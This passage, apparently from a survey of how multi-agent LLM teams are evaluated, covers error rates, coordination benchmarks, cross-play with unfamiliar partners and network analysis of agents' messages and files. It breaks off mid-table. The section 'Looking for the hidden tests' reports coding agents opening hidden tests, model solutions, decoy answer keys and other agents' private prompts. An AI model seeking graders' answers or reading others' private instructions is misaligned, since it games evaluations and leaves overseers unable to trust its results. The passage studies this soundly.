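Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised ones 4.4 times. These factors can't be ratios of failure rates. A single agent failed 53.4% of the time, so even a team that failed every task would have had only 1.9 times as many failures.

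The larger figures use the tokens in the traces to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. The figure of 17.2 is therefore puzzling, because independent agents exchange no messages, and Kim and colleagues found no coordination failures among them when they classified errors. The relative failure rate is easier to interpret. Kim and colleagues put it at about 1.1 to 1.3, while their published averages imply 0.98 to 1.18, so the topology had a modest effect on wrong answers in either case.

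Stronger evidence supports the value of checking. Agents overlooked something already established in 8.3% of cases with an orchestrator, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. The independent teams had no such check, and they had no vote because the system joined the agents' outputs without comparing them. Their poor results therefore don't show that separate attempts are useless when something picks the best answer.

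A team can lose to a single agent even when its checks work, because it spreads its token budget over more turns. All systems had a budget averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per task, which leaves about 670 tokens per turn for a single agent but only 110 for a hybrid team. However, Kim and colleagues elsewhere describe the extra turns as extra tokens, so it is unclear how many tokens the teams actually used. They also measure coordination efficiency, which is the success rate divided by the number of turns relative to a single agent. For the hybrid team this is 0.452 ÷ (44.3 ÷ 7.2) = 0.07, compared with 0.47 for one agent.

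### Do the results hold for newer models?

The closest thing to a replication is a check that Kim and colleagues did themselves with three later models, all on BrowseComp-Plus.

| Model | One agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% |

The models that did worse alone gained more from working in a team, as the original study would predict. With only 100 tasks per result, GPT-5.2's gain could easily be due to chance, but the Gemini gains are larger. Independent teams of Gemini agents also did slightly better than a single Gemini agent, unlike most independent teams in the original experiments.

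The formula for choosing an architecture did not transfer as well. In the original study, it picked the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations. In three tests with newer models, it predicted that the hybrid team would do best and was wrong each time. These tests cover only one benchmark, and stronger models have appeared since, so they don't show whether current agents still do worse on tasks like PlanCraft.

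### Comparing gains with costs

*ST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 100 scientific research tasks, combines several comparisons between a team and a single agent. The win rate is the share of tasks on which the team scores higher, and the mean gain is the average difference in scores. A team can win most tasks and still score lower on average. If it wins 60 tasks by 0.05 each and loses 40 by 0.10 each, its win rate is 60%, but its mean gain is 0.6 × 0.05 − 0.4 × 0.10 = −0.01.

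*ST-Bench* also measures efficiency as the mean gain divided by the additional time relative to a single agent. A team that gains 0.06 and takes 2.5 times as long has an efficiency of 0.06 ÷ 1.5 = 0.04. If the additional time is close to zero, this ratio becomes very large, so the benchmark never divides by less than 0.1.

Measuring cost per agent can make a larger team look cheaper than it is. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents built web applications, and tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but total tokens kept rising as the teams grew. For example, if four agents use 10,000 tokens each and eight use 7,000 each, the larger team uses 30% fewer tokens per agent but 40% more in total. The owner pays for the total, so the larger team's results have to be worth the extra cost.

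### Wasted work

A total cost doesn't show which work was unnecessary. The GEMMAS method represents a run as a graph of messages between agents and measures unnecessary work with the unnecessary path ratio, the share of paths through the graph that do not contribute to the result.

In the discount team, information can travel from the planner to the checker through either coder A or coder B. Suppose the owner lets coder A message coder B, which adds a third path from the planner through coder A and then coder B to the checker. If coder B learns nothing from coder A's message, one of the three paths is unnecessary and the ratio is 33%.

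The tester can cut a link and repeat the run to find out whether the link contributed anything. A link that looks wasteful in clean runs may still be useful when something breaks. For example, the spare link in Zhou and colleagues' flat teams might have counted as waste until the main message got lost.

*ForestBench* (2026) instead compares a run's graph with a collection of reference graphs. Matching agents and matching links each make up 40% of the similarity score, and the overall shape makes up 20%. References score higher if they are correct and simple and use few tokens. The comparison takes milliseconds and doesn't use a model as a judge. But a team that finds a good solution unlike any of the references may score poorly, so the result depends on how complete the collection is.

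### Milestones and equal scores

Evaluators can also examine a run by dividing its task into milestones. *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to detect when a team reaches each milestone and which agents contributed. If a task has M milestones and agent j in a team of N agents contributes to nⱼ of them, the team's score is (n₁ + … + n_N) ÷ (N × M).

This formula gives a lower score when agents divide the work. Suppose four agents complete all eight milestones. If each agent handles two milestones alone, the score is 8 ÷ 32 = 0.25. If all four work on every milestone, the score is 32 ÷ 32 = 1, even though they may have done the same work four times. Zhu and colleagues found that the score fell as they increased the team from one agent to seven, and attributed this to collaboration becoming harder. Part of the fall may come from the formula, since a team of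 N agents that completes every milestone with one agent on each scores 1 ÷ N.

A language model also rated the agents' communication and planning, and the coordination score was the average of the two ratings. In one test, five agents each investigated a different possible cause of a database fault. Teams running on GPT-3.5-turbo and teams running on GPT-4o-mini both scored 45.00 on the task, but the first had a coordination score of 60.89 and the second 43.22.

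A team can score high on coordination and still do badly at its task. In Minecraft building tasks, Llama-3.1-70B had the highest coordination score of the five models, 75.00, and the lowest task score, 0.21. The judge may have rewarded well-written messages rather than useful ones.

The experiments by Kim and colleagues offer a clearer case, because comparing their centralised and hybrid teams doesn't depend on a rating of teamwork. The centralised teams succeeded 46.3% of the time and the hybrid teams 45.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. But the hybrid teams took 60% more turns, and their rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, was 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for the centralised teams. An owner who looked only at success rates would have had no reason to prefer either type of team.

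## Testing coordination with unfamiliar partners

A team can coordinate well because its agents share a convention that nobody wrote down. Suppose both coders in the discount team treat every discount as a fraction without ever discussing units. This saves messages, and every price is right. Then the owner replaces coder B with another company's agent, which programs just as well but expects percentages, and the shop charges $199.70 again. No test of the original team would have revealed this weakness, because its members followed the same convention in every run.

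### Two levers

In a simpler version, two agents each pull one of two levers without communicating. They get 2 points for pulling any lever and 8 more if they pull the same one. Pair A trains together and settles on the left lever, while pair B settles on the right. The table shows the score for each combination.

| | Partner from pair A | Partner from pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent from pair A | 10 | 2 |
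| Agent from pair B | 2 | 10 |

In self-play (the diagonal), an agent works with its training partner or a copy of itself. In cross-play, it works with an agent it didn't train with. Self-play averages 10 points here and cross-play averages 2, so 8 of the 10 points depend on a convention that only the original pair shares.

The gap between self-play and mixed-pair scores is harder to interpret when the agents differ in skill. Suppose a strong agent scores 10 in self-play, a weak agent scores 4 in self-play, and the two score 4 together. The mixed score is 3 points below the self-play average of 7, but the weak agent's lack of skill may explain the difference. A mixed score below both self-play scores is better evidence that the agents' conventions conflict.

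Roles can matter too, since an agent may give instructions better than it follows them. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, therefore define the cross-play score of agents i and j as the average over both ways of assigning the roles:

J(i, j) = ½ × [score with i in role 1 and j in role 2 + score with j in role 1 and i in role 2]

### Hanabi and other-play

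Research on ad hoc teamwork studies how an agent can join an unfamiliar team, such as a robot joining other robots to play football. The newcomer usually learns about its teammates as it plays. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) studied what they call zero-shot coordination, in which agents have no time to learn about each other.

Researchers have tested coordination with unfamiliar partners on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players give each other hints about colours and ranks, and try to build five stacks in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points. Agents that train together can give hints private meanings. For example, *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes how a hint of "blue" can come to mean "play your leftmost card".

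Other-play discourages such conventions by relabelling the colours at random for each agent during training. One agent's "blue" may be the other's "red", so a convention tied to blue stops working.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a game in which two agents each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play leads each pair to one of the nine, but if agents from different pairs choose among those nine at random, they match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. Other-play leads both agents to the 0.9 lever, the only one they can identify without agreeing on labels.

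Hu and colleagues trained 12 Hanabi agents with each of four methods, varying the random starting point and the design of the neural network.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The methods performed almost equally well in self-play, so testing only self-play would have missed the differences between them. The extra task, in which agents predict whether a card is safe to play or discard, improved coordination with unfamiliar partners even more than other-play did. Other-play removes only conventions that depend on the labels it shuffles. One agent trained with it used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that still works when the colours are shuffled.

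Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play bot and one with a leading self-play bot. The players averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot. The self-play bot had scored 20.99 in cross-play, but its partners there differed from it only in their random starting point, so they were too similar to it for that score to predict how well it would play with people.

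In 2019, Carroll and colleagues addressed human partners more directly, using Overcooked, a video game in which players share a kitchen. Hu and colleagues describe the approach as building a model of human players from observed behaviour, then training an agent to work well with that model. Such an agent can learn human habits instead of private conventions, but only the habits that the model captures.

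### Melting Pot

Hanabi players all want the same result. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) extended the test to games where players' interests partly or wholly conflict.

Melting Pot tests agents, called the focal population, alongside unfamiliar bots, called the background population. Developers can train their agents as much as they like on the substrate (the game's map, objects and rules), but never with the background bots.

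In resident mode, the focal agents are the majority, which tests whether they keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar agents are present. In visitor mode, they are the minority and may have to adapt to the unfamiliar agents' conventions. A third mode, universalization, fills every place with copies of one focal agent to show what happens if every agent behaves the same way.

The score is the average reward of the focal agents alone, rescaled so that the worst agent tested gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst is usually an agent that acts at random, and the best is often an "exploiter" trained directly on the test scenario. If the random agent earns 2 points, the exploiter 18 and the focal agents an average of 10, their score is (10 − 2) ÷ (18 − 2) = 0.5.

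Focal agents (the ones being tested) can score well by exploiting the bots in the background population, so Leibo and colleagues suggest also measuring the bots' rewards. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), which expanded the test suite from about 85 scenarios to over 250, keeps this secondary measure.

The original experiments show why training scores are not enough. In a game where cooperation is risky for the individual, some agents trained to maximise the group's total reward did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts, but with unfamiliar bots they scored closer to the random agent. They had only practised cooperating, so bots that didn't cooperate could exploit them.

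### The Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the NeurIPS 2024 conference that applied Melting Pot's approach to language-model agents. The agents played characters in five kinds of text-based situation: merchants haggling, workers deciding whether to strike, friends choosing a pub, villages negotiating an alliance, and contestants on a reality show.

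Twenty-five teams submitted agents. The teams could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers judged the agents on 14 new scenarios, in both resident and visitor modes. The best agents then played each other in a cross-play round.

The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the theoretical minimum (0) to the maximum (1). Only five agents did significantly better than a simple "rational agent" baseline. Scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or following conventions each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

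Several entrants said their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios, so the entrants may have tuned them too closely to those scenarios. All the agents had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, which sometimes produced meaningless output. Using one model made the contest fairer, but meant it couldn't show how well different developers' models work together.

### Mixing models from different developers

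In the driving experiment described earlier, Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned the clashing models on examples that GPT-4 wrote and people reviewed, but gave the comparison models no such training. A pair fine-tuned on the same country's rules would be a better baseline, because it would show whether fine-tuning alone had made the models worse drivers.

Models can also arrive at clashing conventions without such training. Hayler and colleagues tested this with a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can turn a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall and let Bob see the animal. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

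The light works perfectly if both players agree on what it means. If they are equally likely to agree or disagree, guessing from it earns an average of 0 points. Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points, so strangers do best by removing it.

Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned the light on for a cat, which worked when it played with itself. In one game with Gemini, GPT-5.2 played Bob and took the light to mean a dog. In its reasoning, each model called its own choice usual or natural, although Gemini also acknowledged that it was arbitrary. Cross-play scores, averaged over ten games per pairing, were well below the safe 5 points.

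More capable models were not reliably better. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe strategy, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. Models could also fail when playing with a copy of themselves. When GPT-5.2 was told in the prompt that its partner was identical, it removed the wall in about 5% of cases instead of 75%. In the remaining cases, it turned the light on for both animals, so Bob could not use the light to tell which animal was there.

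Hayler and colleagues improved the results by giving all the agents the same written principles for coordinating with strangers, after which the agents consistently chose the safe 5 points. Like other-play, this method requires developers to agree on a general approach in advance, but not on a strategy for each game.

Agents that can talk to each other can agree on a convention, but they don't always do so. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave two agents different halves of a maze map and required them to agree on every move. In one run, two copies of Grok 3 miscommunicated because one gave coordinates as row and column while the other read them as column and row.

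Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models alone and with copies of themselves, then paired some of them with different models, with at least 50 runs per pairing. The score was how much of the distance to the goal the pair covered, as a share of the total. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.77 when o3 spoke first, but 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. In the examples they examined, o3 defined a coordinate system when it spoke first, but partly copied its partner's vaguer style when it spoke second. A single opening message from o3 also substantially improved the results of two weaker models working together.

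GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which come from different developers, did worse together than either did with a copy of itself. A difference in skill alone would not easily explain this. Most other mixed pairs did no better than the stronger model did with a copy of itself.

Other studies found less evidence of clashing conventions. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) report that when the language models Grok-3-mini and o4-mini played Hanabi together, their cross-play scores fell between the two models' self-play scores. One possible reason is that these models learned from much of the same human writing, while the older agents invented their own conventions. But the result comes from a single pairing, and even the best language models' self-play scores were well below those of the older agents.

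Mixing models can also help. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026), a team with GPT-5.4 as the planner and MiniMax-M2.7 carrying out the plan scored 76.2%, compared with 68.2% for the best team using one model for both roles. Part of this advantage may come from having more mixed teams to choose from, since four models allow 12 mixed pairs but only four same-model pairs. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), however, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1-nano averaged 0.731 together, while Sonnet alone averaged 0.869.

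These two results provide little evidence about the conventions of unfamiliar partners. When one designer assigns the roles and writes the instructions for both models, the instructions can supply the shared convention. And a comparison with Sonnet alone cannot show whether a lower score is due to the partner being unfamiliar or weak. To tell these apart, a tester also needs the score of two Sonnets working together.

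### Choosing the pool of partners

A cross-play score depends on which partners are in the pool. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) tested agents trained with other-play in three-player Hanabi. They scored 23.98 with themselves and 17.36 with agents from other training runs, but only 12.18 with Clone Bot, an agent that imitates human players. In a cooking task in *NestRL* (2026), a language-model agent succeeded every time with partners that did not adapt to it, but only 33% of the time with partners that adapted and had different abilities.

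The easiest pool of partners to assemble consists of agents from other training runs of the same method. A low score with these partners is a serious warning, but a high one may only mean that they are near-copies of the agent being tested, as with the self-play bot in the human Hanabi test. Melting Pot instead uses bots trained to show chosen behaviours, such as helping to clean a river only if others do. Such a pool can cover behaviour that an agent's own training would never produce, but only if a designer thinks of it. A contest like Concordia adds other people's ideas, although the entrants may all be trying to satisfy the same rules.

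If testers draw partners at random from the population that the agent will meet, they can estimate how well it will work with the rest. The number of partners then matters more than the number of games with each. An agent that works well with all ten partners in a test could still fail with up to about 26% of the population, at 95% confidence (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 5%), even if it played a thousand games with each partner.

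Researchers usually choose test partners from well-known models that they can access and afford, rather than at random, and several may come from the same developer. A good score therefore shows how well an agent coordinates with those partners, and perhaps with others that behave similarly, but not with a new model or an agent with unusual instructions. Success in pairs also doesn't establish how an agent will do in a larger group, such as the mixed-model world in Emergence World, a simulation discussed later.

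An average can also hide one very poor partner. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, removing the worst of the 12 agents raised the cross-play average for standard training with other-play from 15.32 to 18.28. An owner who can't choose the agent's partners therefore needs to see the worst pairing as well as the average. The owner should also keep some partners out of development so that the final test includes partners the agent hasn't met.

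## Measuring coordination from messages and shared files

A team's score doesn't show how its agents worked together. Two teams can pass the same tests after one sent ten messages and the other a hundred, and it is rarely clear from the finished code which agents misunderstood each other. A message log helps, but agents can also coordinate by reading and writing the same files, which the log doesn't record.

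### A run as a network in time

Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, record both messages and the use of shared files. They represent each run as a temporal network, in which the nodes are agents and files and the links between them are time-stamped. A message is a link from one agent to another, a write is a link from an agent to a file, and a read is a link from a file to an agent. Each link also has a size and a count of the tokens used. The counts are approximate, since the software reports tokens per turn and one turn can include several actions.

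Suppose the discount team gets a shared folder, and any agent may now message any other. A short run might look like this:

| Order | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | The planner messages coder A |
| 2 | The planner messages coder B |
| 3 | The planner writes the plan to a file |
| 4 | Coder A reads the plan |
| 5 | Coder B reads the plan |
| 6 | Coder A asks coder B a question |
| 7 | Coder B answers |
| 8 | Coder A asks coder B another question |
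| 9 | Coder B writes the checkout file |
| 10 | The checker reads the checkout file |

An agent's degree is the number of other agents it exchanged messages with. The planner and both coders have a degree of 2 and the checker has 0, so the mean is 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. Density is the share of possible pairs that exchanged messages, here 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5. (The communication density in *SILO-BENCH* counts messages instead of pairs, so it can exceed 1.)

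Destefanis and Aste mostly use a stricter rule that links two agents only if one of them sent the other at least two messages. This rule links only the coders, so the mean degree falls to 0.5 and the density to 1 ÷ 6 = 0.17.

These calculations ignore the order of events. *Higher-Order Aggregate Networks in the Analysis of Temporal Networks* (2015) describes this as the most common way to study time-stamped links, but it can mislead. If coder B had written the checkout before reading the plan, the network would contain the same links, even though the plan could not have influenced the code. For this kind of reason, *Temporal Networks* (2011) says that many methods for temporal networks need to differ from those for static networks.

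The checker looks isolated if only messages count. Including files shows that information can pass from the planner to the checker through the plan, coder B and the checkout file. Files also differ from messages in who can read them and when. The planner wrote the plan once and two agents read it, and an agent that joined after the planner had stopped could still read it. The AI Village's empty contact list misled agents long after its author created it.

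Agents may coordinate through files that nobody intended for communication. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) gave two agents complementary halves of a calculation and gave two others separate tasks. It reports that agents can coordinate through a shared store without being told to collaborate or knowing that others share it.

### 1,902 runs of coding teams

Destefanis and Aste recorded 1,902 runs, all with the same version of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the programming tool Claude Code. A fixed set of hidden tests graded each run as a success or a failure. There were two main tasks:

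- In the distributed task, each agent held part of the specification for a function that processes orders. One part covered discounts, for example, and another the sorting of the results. The agents had to piece the whole specification together.
- In the chained task, each agent owned one or more consecutive steps of a calculation. The agents had to agree on how to pass data from one step to the next.

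Most teams had one, two, four or eight agents, and a longer version of the chained task went up to 16. Teams were either flat or had a coordinator, whose only distinction was being given that title in its prompt. Under the rules on shared files, some teams could write only the final product, some could use files as they liked, and some had to coordinate through them. In some versions, two agents held contradictory rules about whether an order for zero items was valid, and the hidden tests enforced one of them. Most configurations had ten runs per collection.

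### Introductions and broadcasts

In one set of runs on the distributed task, teams of two, four and eight sent an average of 6.1, 28.5 and 71.3 messages. A team of two has 2 possible sender-receiver pairs and a team of eight has 56, so the average per pair fell from about 3.1 messages to 1.3.

Destefanis and Aste conclude that most of the growth comes from an early round of introductions, meaning the first message from one agent to another. In one collection of runs, 90% of the pairs that ever communicated did so within about the first fifth of the messaging period. In the other collection, teams of eight took about three fifths of the period to reach 90%.

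The counts are compatible with this explanation, since up to 56 of the 71 messages could be first contacts. But the network doesn't include the text of the messages, so a first message may have been a greeting or a detailed question. Many agents also kept talking after the first contact. In teams of eight on this task, the average agent had 5.47 of 7 possible partners under the stricter rule, although an introduction and one follow-up are enough to satisfy that rule.

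Some of the growth also came from agents with too little to do. The specification had four parts, so four agents in a team of eight held none. These four sent 62% of the messages because they had to ask the others for everything.

The task was a chain of 16 steps, which gave every agent some work. Teams of 4, 8 and 16 agents sent an average of 21.4, 47.0 and 46.8 messages per run, so the total stopped growing after eight agents. Unlike teams of 8, teams of 16 mostly used broadcasts, which go to the whole team. Broadcasts rose from 12.3 to 34.0 per run between the two sizes, while messages to a single agent fell from 34.6 to 12.2.

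Destefanis and Aste say that adding agents no longer increases the number of messages at this point, but this is true only of messages sent. If every broadcast reaches all the other agents, a team of eight receives about 12.3 × 7 + 34.6 = 121 messages, and a team of 16 receives about 34.0 × 15 + 12.2 = 522.

The task largely determined which agents kept communicating with each other. The table uses the stricter rule for flat teams that could use files freely. Clustering is the share of cases in which two partners of the same agent are also partners of each other.

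| Task and team size | Mean degree | Density | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed, 4 agents | 2.92 of 3 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Distributed, 8 agents | 5.47 of 7 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Chained, 4 agents | 1.57 of 3 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Chained, 8 agents | 2.99 of 7 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| 16-step chain, 16 agents | 0.28 of 15 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

An agent in a chain mainly needs to agree with its neighbours, while every agent in the distributed task needs information from all the others. The 16-agent teams in the last row succeeded in all 20 runs despite their low density.

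### When shared files save tokens

On the distributed task, teams that had to coordinate through files produced about 25% fewer output tokens with four agents and 42% fewer with eight than teams that could choose how to coordinate. The reduction with eight agents was 36% in one collection and 49% in the other. Teams that had to use files also reread less text, about 6.6 million tokens per run compared with 10.5 million.

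On the chained task, the same rule increased output tokens by 17% at four agents and 10% at eight. In the 16-agent teams, it raised token use from 333,000 to 578,000 per run without improving success. These agents already passed their work along in files, so the rule added files without replacing many messages. Before imposing such a rule, an owner can check a few traces to see whether agents repeat the same information to one teammate after another. If they do, a shared file will probably help.

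The advantage of a shared file should also depend on the number of readers. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found no significant difference in success between pairs of agents that exchanged messages through a shared file and pairs that used private inboxes. But in a pair, each message has only one reader, so a shared file doesn't reduce the number of messages an agent has to write.

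Files can also allow automatic checks. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AECP*, replaced free-form messages with structured records of agents' discoveries and their agreements on how their code should fit together. A program showed each agent the relevant discoveries and checked finished code against the agreements. These teams' average share of tests passed was 28.2% higher than that of teams using messages and 10.6% higher than that of a single agent, though the single agent used fewer tokens. Because the method both changed the channel and added checks, the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the files alone.

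### A coordinator in name only

If giving one agent the title of coordinator changed how a team worked, messages should have concentrated on that agent. Destefanis and Aste looked for links that carried a disproportionate share of an agent's messages. In teams of eight, they found no such links among 1,170 on the distributed task and two among 1,077 on the chained task.

This test can miss a moderate hub. Under the standard formula, an agent with seven partners must exchange about 39% of its messages with one of them before the test flags that link. A coordinator that received twice as many of the agent's messages as any other partner would account for only 25%.

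The success rates also don't support appointing a coordinator this way. In a later repetition with teams of eight that held contradictory rules, flat teams succeeded in 69 of 91 runs and teams with a coordinator in 69 of 93. The true effect could still be a gain or loss of more than ten percentage points. Success doesn't measure arbitration very well, because a team could settle the disagreement and still fail by choosing the rule that the tests rejected.

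The result applies only to a title in one agent's prompt. A coordinator that controls who can send messages, or that must approve the final code, might have a different effect.

### The rounding rule between two owners

The most informative failure came from an eight-step invoice calculation. Step 7 had to pass on the tax unrounded, and step 8 had to round every figure once. Rounding earlier can change an invoice, because three taxes of $0.014 add up to $0.03 if each is rounded first, but $0.04 if only the total is rounded.

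Teams of two and four succeeded in nine runs out of ten. At both sizes, one agent owned steps 7 and 8 and saw both instructions. In teams of eight, each step had a different owner, and all ten runs failed at the boundary between steps 7 and 8. Each agent's step was correct, and the finished code ran without an error.

The network shows that the boundary lay between two owners and that the larger teams sent more messages than the teams of four, but not what the teams discussed. Destefanis and Aste had to read the transcripts to learn that rounding came up in all ten runs but the teams never settled it. They also needed the specification and the repeated test failures to identify the cause.

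Ownership alone would not have singled out this boundary, because eight steps with eight owners have seven boundaries and the network gives no reason to suspect the last one more than the other six. The owner can still use the network to make a short list of places to test. One remedy is to make a single agent responsible for each boundary and for a test that runs both steps together.

Similar failures occur in code from real projects. Mediratta and colleagues gave two agents separate requests that affected the same code. In the tasks where the two pieces had to work together, 53% of the failures by Claude Opus 4.8 agents involved code that merged without a conflict but had mismatched names, function inputs or data shapes. The checks by Xue and colleagues can catch many such mismatches, but would probably miss the rounding error, because a rounded and an unrounded tax are both valid numbers.

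In another group of tasks, the two requests required conflicting changes to the same code. One Opus 4.8 agent with both requests succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 16% for two agents that worked in parallel without knowing about each other. Free-form messages raised the pairs' success rate to only 20%. Letting the second agent start from the first agent's finished code raised it to 54%, although taking turns would become slow with many agents. Even pairs that agreed on a correct design sometimes failed, for example because each agent left the merging to the other. *CooperBench* (2026) likewise found that coding agents depart from their commitments even after communicating effectively.

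### Matching communication to dependencies

Software researchers studied this problem in human teams long before language models. Socio-technical congruence measures how well the communication between people matches the dependencies in their work. Wagstrom and Herbsleb (2008), in *Individualized Socio-Technical Congruence*, give the usual formula. Matrix A records who works on which task, and matrix D records which tasks depend on each other. The people who need to coordinate are then the nonzero entries of

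C = A × D × Aᵀ

Congruence is the fraction of required pairs that coordinated. In the discount team, the checkout depends on the discount function, so coders A and B are a required pair. If they are the only required pair, congruence is 0 in the original team, where the coders could not message each other, and 1 in the run with ten events above.

In *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures*, Cataldo and Herbsleb (2013) studied two large company projects and found fewer failures where congruence was higher. They counted two developers as coordinating if they belonged to the same team. From the lowest to the highest congruence observed, the estimated probability that a file was involved in a failure fell by 18.6% in one project and 7.6% in the other.

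But *In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence* (Mauerer, Joblin and colleagues, 2021) found no relation between a similar measure and either bugs or the amount of rewritten code in 25 open-source projects. In ten open-source projects, Wagstrom and Herbsleb found that developers with higher congruence fixed bugs faster, but those who communicated with more people fixed them more slowly, possibly because harder bugs require more discussion.

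In teams of agents, a missing link between two owners is a reasonable warning, but a link is weak evidence that they agree. If the owners of steps 7 and 8 discussed rounding with each other, the measure would have counted them as coordinated in every failed run.

### Looking for the hidden tests

In the main experiment, the hidden tests and model solutions were outside the agents' working folders, but the agents could still open them. They opened the tests in 234 runs and a model solution in 77. In 129 runs, an agent opened another agent's private prompt. The prompts neither asked the agents to look for these files nor forbade it.

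Destefanis and Aste then did 244 more runs with teams of eight on the distributed task. They moved the real files and left decoys that had the same names but contained only placeholders. In 80% of these runs, at least one agent opened the decoy for the hidden tests. A task score can't show this behaviour, because a team that copies the answer gets the same grade as one that works it out.

Destefanis and Aste interpret it as a search for the answer key. That is plausible, but programmers routinely look for tests, and nobody had told the agents that these were off limits. The figure also counts whole teams. If the eight agents in a team act independently, each needs only an 18% chance of opening the file for at least one agent to open it in 80% of teams. The experiment didn't test single agents under the same conditions, so it can't show whether working in a team made the search more likely.

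The decoys also made it possible to check whether access to the answers had distorted the other results. Teams that had to use files still sent far fewer messages, 26 per run instead of 134 when their members held contradictory rules. With coordination files forbidden, flat teams had earlier succeeded in 20 of 20 runs and teams with a coordinator in 6 of 10, but with the decoys the two did equally well.

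### Two collections, two growth rates

Destefanis and Aste collected the flat teams' runs twice, with identical prompts and the same model version. The number of messages differed significantly between the two collections in 13 of the 27 matched configurations on the distributed task, and in none of the 27 on the chained task. In one of those 13, the average was 31.4 messages per run in one collection and 2.0 in the other.

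The two collections also gave incompatible growth rates for messages on the distributed task. Assuming that messages grow in proportion to nᵇ, where n is the number of agents, the estimate of b was 1.76 in one collection and 2.44 in the other, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Doubling the number of agents would multiply the messages by 3.4 with the first exponent and by 5.4 with the second.

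The higher rate also weakens the case for introductions. It implies that a team of eight sends about 29 times as many messages as a team of two. The larger team has 28 times as many sender-receiver pairs, so the number of messages per pair would hardly change.

Destefanis and Aste attribute the difference to the freedom agents have in how they organise for the distributed task. That freedom could make runs vary widely, but the intervals should then have been wide and overlapping too. Something else probably differed between the collections, such as the provider's systems, which can change while the model name stays the same. More runs in one batch would not reveal such a difference, so a tester should spread the runs over several separate batches.

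The logs also have gaps. Agents can read and write files through a shell, the computer's text interface, and the network does not include these operations. In ten runs, the final product had no recorded write for this reason. A missing write is easy to notice because the file exists, but a missing read leaves no such evidence, so the number of missing reads is unknown. Some teams may therefore have shared more information than their networks show.

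All the networks also come from one model, one programming tool and small artificial Python tasks. Mediratta and colleagues tested four models on code from real projects, and with every model, agents working in parallel did worse than a single agent. That supports the finding that boundaries between owners are a weak point. Their experiments used only pairs of agents, though, so they can't confirm how messages grow in larger teams.

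## Statistical tests for emergence

Researchers can look for emergence in agents' behaviour by testing whether the state of the whole group predicts something that no agent's state predicts alone. This definition of emergence comes from information theory and is narrower than the informal idea of a pattern that nobody specified for any agent. A network of messages and files shows which agents could have influenced each other, but not whether the group does anything that its members don't explain individually. Some groups also coordinate without sending messages.

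### Mutual information

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. A report of the toss that is always correct carries one bit of information about it. A report that is right 75% of the time carries about 0.19 bits, and a random guess carries none. Mutual information is zero only if two things are independent, so it can reflect relationships that a correlation can miss because they don't follow a straight line.

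With two sources and one outcome, a tester can calculate the information from each source and from both together. These numbers don't directly show whether the sources repeat each other or complement each other. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed partial information decomposition to separate these cases. It divides the information that sources X₁ and X₂ carry about an outcome Y into four parts:

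I(X₁, X₂; Y) = unique₁ + unique₂ + redundancy + synergy

Unique information comes from only one source, redundancy is information that each source carries by itself, and synergy is information that the sources carry only together. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, illustrate synergy and redundancy with two letters. If one contains an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it, the reader needs both, so the information is synergistic. If both contain the same plain message, the information is redundant.

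The table shows two cases in which the outcome is a single bit. In the first, the outcome is the exclusive-or of two fair bits, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. In the second, both bits are copies of the outcome.

| Information about the outcome | Exclusive-or | Two copies |
|---|---|---|
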